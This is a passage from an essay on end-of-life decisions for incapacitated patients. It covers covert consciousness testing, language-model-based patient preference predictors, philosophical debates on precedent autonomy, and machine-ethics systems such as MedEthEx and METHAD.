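If *s* is 38%, as it was for the visibly responsive patients, *p* is about 65% with no false results, 60% with a false-result rate of 5%, and 27% with a rate of 20%. Hidden responders may not pass as often as visible ones, so these figures mainly show how much the estimate of *p* depends on the error rates. Pass rates at the six centres ranged from 2% to 45%, partly because the centres used different methods and recruited different patients.

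Later studies have not resolved this uncertainty. *Detection of Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (Gorenshtein, Leibovitch and Young) pooled studies published up to 2025 and found that 31.5% of unresponsive patients passed tests that asked them to perform a task. Studies with more EEG sessions per patient found more responders. Awareness fluctuates, so extra sessions may catch patients when they are more aware, but each session also adds another chance of a false result. *Detecting cognitive motor dissociation by functional near-infrared spectroscopy* (2025) used light to measure blood flow and found responses in 13 of 19 patients who visibly followed commands and 7 of 44 who did not.

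A positive result matters even if the patient never communicates, because it can change the prognosis. *The Covert Consciousness Dilemma* (McDonough, 2026) reports a study in which 41% of intensive care patients with hidden responses could manage basic daily tasks within a year, compared with 10% of the others. A predictor that assumed the worse prognosis would estimate what the patient would want in the wrong circumstances. But families will usually have to decide without a scan. Few hospitals can run these tests, and about 70% of intensive care deaths from traumatic brain injury follow the withdrawal of treatment, often within three days.

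### Why following a command does not show capacity

To have the capacity to refuse treatment, a patient must be able to appreciate what each option would mean for their own life, as Istace explains in *Empowering the voiceless* (2022). A patient who imagines tennis on request has understood a sentence and paid attention long enough to act on it, but may still not know that they have been injured or that they would die without the ventilator.

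*Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* (Graham, 2020) describes a man who used mental imagery to answer yes-or-no questions. He correctly identified his name, the year and where he was. He also knew the name of a support worker he had met only after his accident, which showed that he could form new memories. He answered that he enjoyed watching hockey on television and was not in pain. Knowing this could improve his care immediately, but none of his answers shows that he could weigh living in his condition against dying. An article in Nautilus raises the question of how anyone could tell whether such a patient had understood if he answered "yes" when asked whether he wanted to die.

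Istace describes a proposal in which doctors would give the patient a short piece of medical information and then ask yes-or-no questions about it. Factual questions would test understanding, and hypothetical questions would test reasoning. For a patient on a ventilator, a doctor might ask, "Would you die if we took the tube out?" and then, "If you were certain to get home, would you want to keep it?" The patient could not ask what a word meant or raise a worry that nobody had thought of, and might tire after a few questions. Depression would also be hard to detect. Istace accepts that the answers might settle minor matters such as pain relief, but thinks the method is not yet reliable enough for decisions about ending life.

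An answer from someone who may lack capacity is still evidence of what they want, and it can change a prediction substantially. Suppose Dunne has had a stroke that leaves him awake but unable to move, and a scanner reads his answer as "stop the ventilator". Before this, the system had estimated a 30% chance that he wants treatment. Suppose also that the scanner reads a deliberate answer correctly 80% of the time, but there is only a 50% chance that he understood the question, and if he did not, his answer is random. The chance that he wants treatment then falls to about 19%, just below the 20% threshold for continuing, so this one answer would change the decision from continuing to stopping.

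### How a language model could change the answer

Yes-or-no answers by imagery have worked only rarely, according to McDonough. Brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into words or actions, have had more success with locked-in patients, who are paralysed but fully conscious. Researchers hope that these devices will eventually help people with disorders of consciousness too. A speech interface typically works in four steps:

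1. Electrodes record brain activity while the person tries to speak.
2. A program trained on that person's earlier attempts to say known sentences estimates the probability of each speech sound.
3. A language model estimates how likely people are to say each possible sequence of words.
4. The program combines the two estimates and displays the most probable sentence.

The combination follows Bayes' rule:

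P(words | signal) ∝ P(signal | words) × P(words)

The first term on the right comes from the patient's brain and the second from the language model. The second term is very useful in ordinary conversation because it turns garbled sounds into sensible sentences, but it is dangerous when a patient says something unexpected about treatment.

Suppose Carol asks her father whether he wants the ventilator on or off. He tries to say "on", and the signal fits "on" twice as well as "off". But a developer has personalised the language model with the father's old emails, and it gives "off" a probability of 70%. The combined scores are 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for "off" and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for "on", so "off" has a probability of 54% and the screen displays "I want it off".

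The calculation is a reasonable estimate of what he meant, if the 70% is right. But Carol would read the sentence as her father's own answer, even though his brain activity had indicated the opposite. She might also treat it as independent confirmation of the prediction, although both came from the same emails. A general language model could cause a similar error if the signal faded after "keep me" and the program added "comfortable" because people often say that in hospitals.

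For treatment decisions, the program should therefore treat the possible answers as equally likely before it reads the signal. In this example, it would report a 67% chance of "on". It should also mark any words the language model supplied and save the original signal so somebody else can check it.

Doctors could add their own checks, which should start with questions whose answers they know, such as whether the patient's name is Walter. At the bedside, six correct yes-or-no answers in a row are one accepted sign that a patient has recovered consciousness. Someone guessing would manage that one time in 64. But if the device reads only 80% of answers correctly, a patient who knew every answer would pass only 26% of the time, so a failure would prove little. Allowing ten attempts would help that patient, but it would also give someone guessing about a 15% chance of passing at least once.

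Next, they should ask both "Do you want us to continue treatment?" and "Do you want us to stop treatment?" If the device is biased towards "yes", the answers will contradict each other. A patient who has mixed up the signals for "yes" and "no" will give consistent but wrong answers, which the questions with known answers should reveal. Finally, the doctors should read the decision back to the patient for confirmation, then repeat the whole process on another day.

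The rule for admitting patients to training with such a device needs the same care. In *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, du Bois, Korik and Hodge (2026) studied 44 people who repeatedly imagined movements while connected to an interface. When Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues rebuilt the admission rule, it accepted 22.2% of patients who had received no command. Adding a test against chance, which the original publication also reports, reduced this to 2.3%.

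Istace also discusses having relatives check whether the answers fit the patient's known values. Carol could notice an answer that made no sense. But if her father had changed his mind, she might reject a true answer because it did not sound like him.

### Content now, but refused treatment earlier

The best-known case of such a conflict is that of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed in *Life's Dominion* (1993). A medical student had described her as one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin imagined that years earlier, while she had capacity, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. If she then caught pneumonia, should doctors give her antibiotics?

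Dworkin thought they should follow her earlier refusal. Graham explains that Dworkin's argument begins with two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are in things we enjoy, such as music or a good meal. Critical interests are in what we believe makes a life good, such as raising children well or staying independent. Critical interests matter more to how well a life goes, and they can be satisfied or frustrated without our noticing.

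Dworkin then argued that we respect people's choices, even foolish ones, so that they can shape their lives according to their own values. In his view, Margo can no longer do this because she has lost her sense of her life as a whole. Her earlier refusal still has authority because she has made no later autonomous choice to replace it, a principle he called precedent autonomy. He added that following the refusal is also best for her, since she still has her critical interests even though she has forgotten them.

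Replying in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser doubted that most people plan their lives as a coherent story, and pointed out that people who sign directives often know little about dementia. Margo can no longer learn more and reconsider, as a person with capacity could. Dresser also thought that doctors have a duty to protect the patient in front of them, who enjoys her life and would lose it for the sake of values she no longer recognises. Dementia might even break so many psychological connections that the earlier woman has little claim to decide for the later one.

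In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska rejected a different step. She argued that people with Alzheimer's can go on valuing things after they have lost any grasp of their lives as a whole. Valuing something is more than wanting it. A woman who values helping others is proud when she helps someone, and would think it a mistake to stop caring about helping. The value is still hers even if she needs someone else to work out how to act on it. Jaworska thought this was enough to give such a patient's present values authority. Her argument does not apply to patients who can still feel pleasure but no longer value anything.

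The three views would require a system to make different predictions:

| View | What the system must predict | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | What Margo would have chosen for this situation when she last had capacity | Her directive and records from before the dementia |
| Dresser | How treatment and the life after it would feel to her now | Her daily pleasure, pain and distress |
| Jaworska | Whether she still values anything, and which treatment would serve it | What she says and does now, including signs of pride or shame |

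A system might give a 95% chance that Margo would have refused antibiotics before her illness and a 90% chance that she would enjoy the months they gave her. Both estimates could be right, but averaging them would be meaningless because one predicts her earlier choice and the other predicts her later enjoyment.

The P4 fits Dworkin's view, since Earp and colleagues want it to identify the values a patient held when last autonomous. A developer would therefore have to exclude records from after that point, or at least label them. Dementia develops gradually, so that point may have no clear date. If Margo wrote fond, confused messages for three years after her diagnosis, a model trained on all her messages would mix her earlier and later views without showing which it had used.

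The predictions Dresser's view requires are the easiest to check, because staff can see whether a patient given antibiotics is distressed by the drip and cheerful afterwards. Researchers could test the predictions Dworkin's view requires only on people who still have capacity. To apply Jaworska's view, somebody would have to talk to Margo repeatedly, since a single cheerful remark could express either a value or a passing mood.

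Dworkin's case is strongest when the earlier person understood what they were refusing. Dresser's objection about ignorance applies much less to a woman who nursed her mother through dementia, saw that her mother was happy, and still refused treatment for herself than to a man who ticked a box on a standard form. A system that questions people in advance should therefore ask, "If you seemed happy, would you still want us to follow this?" The answer wouldn't persuade someone who denies that the earlier person may decide at all, but it would show whether the refusal was meant to cover a contented life.

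### When injury changes what a person values

A patient with a brain injury may also have formed new values and be unable to tell anyone. Graham describes a fictional patient, Frieda, a 32-year-old in a vegetative state two months after a car hit her bicycle. Her husband thinks she would refuse to live with severe disability, based on what she said about her grandmother's last years. Her parents and sister think she could have a good enough life with support.

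Dworkin assumes that a person who loses capacity also loses the ability to form new critical interests. Graham argues that this may be false for a patient with hidden awareness. When one apparently vegetative patient watched a suspenseful film, his brain responded much as healthy viewers' brains did, which suggests he could follow a plot and anticipate what might happen next. Someone who can do that might also be able to think about the course of their own life. If Frieda has revised her values, following her old ones would not respect her autonomy, even on Dworkin's terms.

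Psychologists call such a revision "response shift", in which people change what they value, or how they judge their lives, after a major change in health. People with capacity also change their minds about treatment, but they can say so. The best evidence for response shift comes from locked-in patients. In one survey that Graham cites, 35.8% of healthy people said they would want treatment withdrawn if they became locked in, and 38.9% were unsure. In another, 72% of locked-in patients described themselves as happy, though happier patients may have been more willing to take part.

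However, patients who are happy may still refuse some treatments. In the same survey of locked-in patients, 58% would not want resuscitation if their heart stopped, although only 7% wanted euthanasia. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30% were happy and would still refuse resuscitation. Even if a system correctly predicted that Frieda would be happy, it could not infer that she would want every treatment.

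Graham concludes that surrogates should give more weight to how the patient is likely to experience life now and later, and less to past values. This goes further than the evidence supports. Values can change, but that does not show that Frieda's have, and Graham accepts that her past values may still be good evidence of her present ones. A predictor would need data on how often people change their minds after such injuries, and in which direction.

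Suppose there was a 70% chance that Frieda would have refused treatment before the accident. If 30% of people who would have refused come to accept it, and nobody changes in the other direction, the chance that she would refuse now is 49%. If 30% of people who would have accepted it also come to refuse, the chance is 58%. Researchers could estimate these rates by comparing people's earlier statements with what they say after recovering the ability to communicate, but those who recover may differ from those who do not.

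### Evidence of earlier wishes, or a claim in its own right?

Earp and colleagues suggest regarding what an incapacitated patient expresses now either as a clue to their earlier wishes or as something that deserves consideration in its own right. The difference matters most when the patient's present behaviour conflicts with strong evidence of those earlier wishes.

Suppose Dunne wakes confused and keeps pushing the ventilator tube away. If the system treats this only as evidence of his earlier values, it should estimate how much more likely he would be to do it if he had always opposed life support than if he had wanted it. Confused patients of both kinds probably push at tubes, so the pushing should barely change the system's estimate of what he wanted. A clear message from the year before, asking for every possible treatment, would easily outweigh it.

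If his resistance is also a claim in its own right, the message does not cancel it. Even if the doctors knew for certain that he had wanted ventilation, they would still have a reason to make the tube less distressing, explain it to him again, or look for a treatment that he would tolerate. They might have to continue despite his resistance, but they would need to justify doing so to the man who was resisting. (A patient who never had capacity has no earlier wishes to set against the present ones.)

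The system should report its estimate of Dunne's earlier wishes separately from a plain record of what he is doing now, because combining them into one percentage would lose this distinction. The record should include when he pushed at the tube, what had just happened, and whether he stopped when somebody held his hand. The family may then find that he is objecting to the pain in his throat, which the nurses can treat without anyone having to decide whether he should live.

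## Does following an accurate prediction respect the patient's autonomy?

Suppose a system correctly predicts that Walter Dunne would refuse the tracheostomy if he woke for an hour with a clear head. His doctors stop the ventilator, and he gets the outcome he would have chosen without having made the choice himself.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a paper on extending preference predictors to children, separates two elements of substituted judgment: the factual question of what the patient would have decided, and the moral claim that the surrogate ought to decide the same way. The technical objections to the P4 concern the factual question, and even a perfect answer to that question would not settle whether the moral claim is true.

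People who disagree about the moral claim often mean different things by autonomy. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty, where the person makes the decision, from autonomy as authenticity, where the decision fits the person's values. Neither a prediction nor a decision by Carol or Martin can give Dunne back his sovereignty, because he isn't the one deciding. Anyone who objects to the machine in particular has to name something that a relative can provide and an accurate prediction cannot.

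### Must the decision rest on the patient's own reasons?

One proposal is that a relative can decide for the right reasons. The argument runs:

1. Respecting a patient's autonomy means deciding for reasons that the patient would accept.
2. A predictor relies on facts, such as age or birthplace, that many patients would not accept as reasons.
3. Following the predictor therefore fails to respect those patients, even when its answer is right.

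The standard example is Jane, an elderly, observant Catholic who thinks her religion bears on how doctors should treat her but her age does not. A lapsed Catholic who campaigns for retired people might think the opposite. A patient preference predictor would use both facts about both women, including the one each considers irrelevant. A P4 could have the same fault, even though it learns from personal data. Marchegiani imagines one that has found a correlation between ordering Chinese food, watching horror films and refusing life support after severe brain damage. Hardly anyone would consider their takeaway orders a reason to refuse life support.

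The bioethicists E. J. Jardas, David Wasserman and David Wendler reply that the predictor uses these facts as evidence of what the patient wants, not as reasons for wanting it. If people born in the American Midwest refuse aggressive treatment more often, a patient's birthplace can help predict their wishes even if it gives them no reason to refuse treatment.

A critic could answer that a surrogate should ignore any evidence the patient would disown. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler therefore set limits on what autonomy covers. They borrow the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a traveller who hears about a stranger's ambitions on a train and strongly hopes she succeeds. Someone who later helped the stranger would not be respecting the traveller's autonomy, because her success is not part of his life. On their account, something is part of our lives if we act to bring it about or if it affects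 us. An unconscious patient is affected by a breathing tube but not by the surrogate's reasons for choosing it.

They test this on a patient called Tilquin, who did not want anyone to consider her birthplace when deciding for her. The predictor has a 75% chance of naming the treatment she would want if it uses her birthplace, and a 55% chance if it doesn't. They accept that her surrogate faces a dilemma, but they think autonomy counts only in favour of using the birthplace. They treat her wish about how the decision is made as a separate consideration, which usually matters less.

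That seems too narrow. Choosing who will speak for you is clearly a use of autonomy, even if the person you choose guesses badly. If Dunne had formally appointed Martin, the hospital could not replace him with a better guesser and claim to have respected Dunne's autonomy. Some wishes about procedure must therefore count. But Dunne would then have given an instruction, as Tilquin did. Jane only has a view about which facts matter, so the argument from reasons is much weaker for patients like her.

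Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler also imagine a game show in which your spouse wins you a million dollars by correctly guessing all your treatment choices. You would want your spouse to use any information that helped, whether or not you thought it was a good reason for making those choices. This is true, but a game show pays only for the result, so the example assumes that only the result matters.

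A related objection comes from law. If one company owns 99% of the blue buses in a town, many lawyers think that figure alone should not make it liable for an accident involving a blue bus. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler answer that a court starts from a presumption in the defendant's favour, while the predictor is for cases with no preferred treatment. Dunne's case does not quite fit that description, because his family set a threshold of 80% before stopping the ventilator, which works much like a presumption. Jardas and colleagues also answer, more convincingly, that the predictor can use many facts at once and that relatives can add evidence about the individual.

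Relatives often fail the argument's test too. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, people deciding for a partner often applied their own reasoning, many because they believed their partner thought the same way. *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* found that earlier discussions made surrogates more confident but no more likely to reason from their partner's point of view. If reaching the right answer for the wrong reasons wrongs Jane, then many devoted spouses wrong their partners in the same way. A critic can accept this, but the objection then applies to surrogates in general.

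### Does respect require understanding?

Starke and Jox argue that a P4 would fall short even if developers solved every technical problem:

1. Respecting a patient's autonomy means understanding and applying the reasoning behind the patient's preferences.
2. That understanding comes from a relationship with the patient and knowledge of their life.
3. A text predictor has no relationship with anyone, so it cannot respect the patient's autonomy, however accurate it is.

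They point out that a decision could match the patient's wishes by chance. If a doctor tossed a coin and it gave the answer Dunne would have given, nobody would call that respect. But the coin would have landed the same way if he had wanted to live, whereas a good predictor would probably have given a different answer. The example therefore shows that a decision must depend on what the patient wanted, but not that the decision-maker must understand why he wanted it.

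In their 2026 reply to critics, Earp and colleagues say that whether a language model "understands" depends on whether the word requires conscious experience. They doubt that surrogate decisions need understanding in either sense. If we know that a grandfather would refuse treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full mental recovery, we can act on that knowledge without knowing his reasons. Doctors must already accept a refusal they don't understand from a patient who has capacity.

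Such a refusal binds the doctors because the patient makes it herself. When the patient is unconscious, understanding her reasons can also help others apply her old wishes to new circumstances. Dunne said he never wanted to end up like his brother. He might find life at home with Carol's help bearable if he dreaded being washed by strangers, but not if he dreaded depending on anyone. In the imagined case the prediction is correct, so understanding the patient's reasons could not improve the outcome. But no real family can be sure that a prediction is correct, and knowing those reasons is one of the few ways to notice when it is wrong.

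Relatives may have less of this knowledge than the argument supposes. Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, studied 90 pairs of spouses, siblings, and parents and children. People ranked 47 statements about the end of life, as a measure of how they saw their own life story. The study found their relatives' predictions of these rankings inadequate. A ranking exercise may miss what a daughter knows about her father but could not put in order. Still, the study is one of the few direct tests of whether relatives understand the whole person better than they predict choices about single treatments.

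Starke and Jox also claim that only another autonomous agent can fully respect a person's autonomy. This would rule out a system that made the decision itself, but not one that only gave advice, because the doctors and relatives who used the advice would be the ones showing respect, just as a doctor can respect wishes she learned through translation software.

They expect this division to break down in practice, because once a P4 had proved more accurate than relatives, no surrogate would be able or allowed to ignore it, and the P4 would in effect decide. In the small test of P4-DT, however, surrogates seem to have adopted its answer in only about a quarter of the cases where they disagreed with it, though it had no long record of success for them to defer to. Starke and Jox also fear that people will hand over the decision to escape the distress of making it. The danger is greater here than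 with a diagnosis, because someone may later discover and correct a mistaken diagnosis.

### Can patients care how others decide for them?

Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, raises an objection that does not depend on what machines can understand. A higher-order preference is a preference about one's preferences, which here includes how other people find out what they are. The argument is roughly this:

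1. Respecting a patient's autonomy includes respecting their wishes about how others work out what they would choose.
2. Some patients would not want a predictor to do it.
3. Using a predictor for those patients is disrespectful in one way, even if it names the right treatment.

Mainz presents this as a reason against the predictor, but not necessarily a sufficient one to reject it. It is the most convincing of the three arguments because it requires only that we take the patient's wishes seriously. However, it applies only to patients who have such a wish. Others might prefer an accurate program to a frightened son, and the argument would then favour the program.

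The case is harder when a patient, like Dunne, never said whether he would object to a P4. A P4 could predict his answer by reading his email, but if he would hate a machine doing that to learn his wishes about ventilators, he would also hate it for this purpose. His family or doctors would have to judge from what they already knew, before anyone opened the records.

### A prediction is not a choice

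Surrogates should put wishes the patient expressed ahead of wishes they have to infer. This rule can be read as being only about evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives the usual wording, in which surrogates honour a directive "as an aid to Substituted Judgment". If that were the directive's only role, a sufficiently accurate predictor could replace or override it.

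The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock rejected this reading in *Deciding for Others* (1990), which Funer and Hempeler quote. Advance directives, they wrote, are "performative, not merely evidentiary". A performative statement does something by being made, as a promise does. A pollster who knows for certain how you would vote has not cast your vote. In the same way, a person who signs a refusal of ventilation decides part of their future, and evidence of their preference, however good, cannot do that for them.

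Whether a directive is only evidence or a choice matters when better evidence contradicts it. Suppose Dunne had signed a refusal of long-term ventilation, and a P4 later gave a 90% chance that he would accept it. If the directive is only evidence, the doctors should weigh it against the prediction and might well continue ventilation. If it is a choice, they should ask whether he made it with capacity, whether it covers this situation and whether he withdrew it. The prediction is a reason to look for signs that he withdrew it, but does not count as a withdrawal.

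Funer and Hempeler also rank recorded wishes above predicted ones as evidence, but which is better evidence depends on the case. A form signed ten years ago may be worse evidence than messages the patient wrote last month, and Earp and colleagues suggest that a P4 could be more up to date than either a directive or a relative. The main reason to rank recorded wishes higher must therefore be that the patient chose them. This reason is stronger in some cases than in others, because someone who discussed ventilation with a doctor and then refused it has made a much fuller choice than someone who signed a standard form without reading it.

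### Should the effort go into recording wishes?

From this ranking, Funer and Hempeler argue that developers should put at least as much effort into advance care planning as into prediction, so fewer families have to guess. They describe software that prompts doctors to raise the subject, stores directives where hospitals can find them, and simulates future states of health so people can think about what they would accept. Language models could explain the options in simpler words. The same tools could steer people towards particular answers or give them invented facts, and software will not remove the taboo on talking about death. Funer and Hempeler still think predictors are useful when planning has failed.

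Earp and colleagues reply that planning has been failing for decades, since many people never record their wishes despite long efforts to persuade them. They also cite a research summary that found no evidence that planning changes decisions at the end of life or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Funer and Hempeler cite other reviews as evidence that it prevents unwanted treatment, and Starke and Jox consider its effectiveness well proven. The benefits probably depend a good deal on the programme.

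Even if planning works, it comes too late for Dunne, and ranking instructions above predictions does not settle how to spend money. Suppose a hospital could use the same budget either to persuade five more patients in a hundred to leave usable instructions, or to help surrogates avoid a mistake for ten in a hundred who left none. An instruction is morally better than a prediction, but that does not make five instructions better than ten avoided mistakes. To choose, hospitals would need to know what each programme achieves.

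Under some proposals, a personalised patient preference predictor (P4) could draft an advance directive while the person still has capacity, and the person could correct and sign it. Signing would turn the prediction into a choice. But in the ACPAgent workshops, participants accepted 9 of the 19 recommendations that contradicted what they had just chosen. People may likewise sign a fluent draft that contradicts their own wishes. For the signature to express a real choice, the software should ask for the person's own answers before showing its draft.

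### Autonomy or identity?

Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, accepts that tools like the P4 may be worth building but thinks their supporters give the wrong justification. He thinks these tools cannot respect the autonomy of a patient who has lost capacity, but could honour the patient's unique identity and ease the burden on the people who have to decide.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) reconstruct Annoni's main argument in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*. In his example, a doctor secretly gives a placebo to a patient who has capacity, reasonably believing she would prefer this. If acting on someone's presumed values were enough to respect their autonomy, the doctor would have respected hers, but he has deceived her about her own treatment. Annoni concludes that acting on presumed values is not respect for autonomy, whether or not the patient has capacity.

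Earp and colleagues answer that respecting autonomy requires different things in different circumstances. Deceiving a patient who has capacity bypasses her decision, but an unconscious patient has no present decision to bypass. Respecting the autonomy he used to have means following his advance directive if there is one, and otherwise his values. They describe a spectrum on which deciding by the patient's own values respects his autonomy less than getting his consent would, but more than deciding by other people's opinion of his interests.

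This answer explains why the placebo is wrong without condemning every surrogate, but some of the supporting examples are weaker. Earp and colleagues cite tissue donation for unspecified future research and emergency treatment of unconscious patients as accepted practices that lack specific consent. But the tissue donors did consent to something, and doctors can justify emergency treatment by its benefit to the patient. The examples show that consent can be broad, but they give less support to the claim that a decision can respect autonomy when the patient consented to nothing.

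The P4 is meant to serve a patient's deeper values, even over a refusal caused by a fear of needles, and this also gives Annoni's argument some support. If the patient had capacity, his doctors would have to accept that refusal. A P4 designed this way could therefore recommend a treatment that he had a right to refuse and would have refused. This would put authenticity above sovereignty, and "honouring his identity" describes it at least as well as "respecting his autonomy".

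If following a prediction respects Dunne's autonomy, anyone who overrules it needs a justification similar to the one they would need for overruling Dunne himself. If following it honours his identity instead, the prediction is one consideration among several, and his children's needs might outweigh it. If autonomy and identity lie on a spectrum, the prediction's weight falls somewhere between the two, and is greater when the prediction is based on things Dunne said about how he wanted to live than when it is based on what men his age usually choose.

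### When the prediction and a relative disagree

Suppose the P4 gives only a 25% chance that Dunne would refuse the tracheostomy, but Carol says he would refuse it. What the doctors should do depends on what kind of statement she is making.

She may be giving her impression of him. If so, her view and the prediction are both evidence, and the doctors should weigh each by its reliability. Or she may be reporting a choice he made. Perhaps ten years ago, after watching a friend die on a ventilator, he told her that he refused long-term ventilation and made her promise to tell the doctors. His recent messages suggest that he has become less opposed to it.

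Suppose Carol's report is five times as likely if her father would now refuse treatment as if he would accept it. As evidence of what he would want now, it raises the probability of refusal from 25% to about 63%. That is below the family's 80% threshold, so the doctors would continue. If they instead treat his words as a choice he made, they could have to stop, provided they were satisfied that he had capacity when he spoke, meant his words to cover a case like this and never withdrew them. A remembered conversation is a less reliable record than a signed document, and his recent messages might show that he had taken his words back. The doctors should still ask Carol exactly what her father said, and when, before they ask how sure she is.

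Critics worry that a prediction would put relatives like Carol on the defensive, as though they had to disprove it. Earp and colleagues answer that families already have to give reasons when they disagree with doctors, and could choose not to see the prediction. They add that disagreeing with the prediction might help a surrogate notice that she is following her own needs, but concede that it might also cause more distress, and that only testing can show whether it does. They also suggest that having a P4 to consult could help a son who has always deferred to a domineering father accept that he must now decide.

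Carol might also claim a say because she is his daughter, regardless of how well she can predict his choices. Several commentators whom Funer and Hempeler cite stress the value of relationships and dialogue, which a predictor cannot replace. When Carol describes the visit to the nursing home and Martin talks about the graduation, they are trying to do right by their father together, and an accurate percentage would not do that for them. Brock, in *What Is the Moral Authority of Family Members to act as Surrogates*, notes that part of a surrogate's authority comes from the democratic process that established how surrogates are appointed, and predicting the patient's choices more accurately does not confer that authority.

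This authority has limits. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler describe a 30-year-old who is unconscious after a car accident and could live another 50 good years after brief treatment. Nobody would let the family refuse that treatment because of their own preferences. But the family has little to decide in that case because the right answer is obvious, unlike in Dunne's case.

They also cite research in which only 21.8% of patients put their family's involvement first when the family did not know their wishes. Leaving the decision to relatives is what those patients want. The widow in the ACPAgent workshops who would accept CPR for her children's sake had a similar concern, because she cared partly about how the decision would affect them. Patients who care more about getting the right treatment have grounds to complain if their relatives decline to look at a reliable prediction, because the patients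 bear the consequences. A doctor could find out which kind of patient she has by asking, "If your family and an accurate prediction disagreed, which should we follow?"

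## How should a system weigh a patient's wishes against their welfare?

Predicting what a patient would choose is not always enough to decide their care. A newborn has no past wishes to predict from, and an adult may refuse a safe cure because of a rumour or demand a treatment that would only harm them. Doctors then have to weigh what the patient wants, if anyone knows it, against what would be good for them. Researchers in machine ethics have been trying to compute that balance since the mid-2000s.

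### MedEthEx

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes JEREMY, an early program that rates the pleasure or displeasure an action would bring each person, multiplies each rating by its likelihood and picks the action with the highest total. Most ethicists reject the theory behind it because it can justify violating one person's rights for the benefit of others. The researchers therefore based their next program, MedEthEx, on several duties that can conflict.

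MedEthEx advises on a single dilemma. A competent adult has refused a recommended treatment, and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Forcing treatment is not an option. The user scores both actions on three duties, taken from the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress:

- Avoiding harm runs from −2, if the action would probably allow severe harm that someone could have prevented, to +2, if it would probably prevent such harm.
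- Doing good runs from −2, if the other action would probably have greatly improved the patient's quality of life, to +2, if this one would.
- Respect for autonomy is −1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a refusal that is not fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting one that is.

A fully autonomous refusal is one the patient makes with enough understanding and without too much outside pressure, pain or irrational fear.

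In one of the researchers' cases, a man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he has no cancer. They scored the case like this:

| | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Accept the refusal | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Advantage of trying again | +2 | +2 | −2 |

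MedEthEx learned from four such cases. The project's ethicist supplied the right answers, drawing partly on Buchanan and Brock's work on surrogate decisions. The program then used inductive logic programming to search for conditions that fit every right answer and no wrong one. It found four, any one of which is enough to make an action preferable. One is that the action is at least one point better at avoiding harm and no more than two points worse on autonomy. In the cancer case, trying again meets this condition, so the health worker should do so.

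Together, the four conditions amount to a rule that a refusal should be accepted unless it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. In those cases, the rule is to try again. This means trying again in seven of the 18 possible combinations of scores and accepting the refusal in the other 11.

Giving each duty a fixed weight and adding up the scores could not have produced this rule. Let *h*, *g* and *a* be positive weights on avoiding harm, doing good and autonomy. Trying again is right in the cancer case only if

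2*h* + 2*g* > 2*a*, so *h* + *g* > *a*

In another of the four cases, a man refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. His refusal is fully autonomous, so the right answer is to accept it. Trying again has an advantage of 4 on each of the first two duties and a disadvantage of 3 on autonomy, which requires

4*h* + 4*g* < 3*a*, so *h* + *g* < 0.75*a*

No positive weights satisfy both. MedEthEx avoids the contradiction by making a fully autonomous refusal decisive, however much harm follows.

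The rule is easy to read and dispute, but the person entering the scores has to make most of the difficult judgments. Suppose Walter Dunne were awake and refused the tracheostomy because he believed that nobody ever comes off a breathing machine. If a doctor thought this mistake made his refusal less than fully autonomous, MedEthEx would advise trying again to change his mind. If another doctor thought he understood well enough, it would advise accepting his refusal. It could not help them decide who was right. It also cannot be used for Dunne as he is, because it covers only patients who can refuse for themselves.

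### METHAD

In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) tried to cover many more dilemmas, including those involving patients without capacity. (Lukas Meier, who led the work, is not the Meier of the Swiss CPR survey.) Their program, METHAD, uses the answers to 20 questions about a case to recommend for or against a treatment.

Some of METHAD's questions cover how the treatment might change the length and quality of the patient's life, and how likely each effect is. Others cover how much risk the patient would accept and whether they would prefer a longer life or a better one. For autonomy, the user rates the patient's capacity on a four-point scale. If capacity is impaired, the user judges how well any advance directive fits the situation, and then how well the surrogate knows the patient's wishes. If nobody knows them, METHAD is meant to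 weigh only benefit and harm. The researchers left out justice because health systems differ on what it requires.

METHAD combines the answers in a fuzzy cognitive map, a network whose points stand for named ideas such as "autonomy" or "gain in life expectancy":

1. Each answer becomes a number and feeds into one or more of the principles, with a positive or negative weight.
2. Each principle adds up its weighted inputs, and an S-shaped function converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.
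3. The principles pass their numbers on to the rest of the network, and the calculation repeats until the numbers settle.
4. The final number runs from 0, strongly against the treatment, to 1, strongly in favour.

A genetic algorithm found the weights. It started with random sets of weights, kept those that produced recommendations closest to the ethicists' answers, and repeatedly combined and altered them.

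The ethicists' answers came from 69 cases, most of them in textbooks. Where a textbook gave no solution, the team's own ethicists stated what a clinical ethics committee would most likely decide. The researchers trained METHAD on two-thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest. They did this three times, dividing the cases differently each time. Its answers matched the ethicists' in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases.

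| Type of case | Number of cases | Agreement in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Patient refuses treatment | 11 | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
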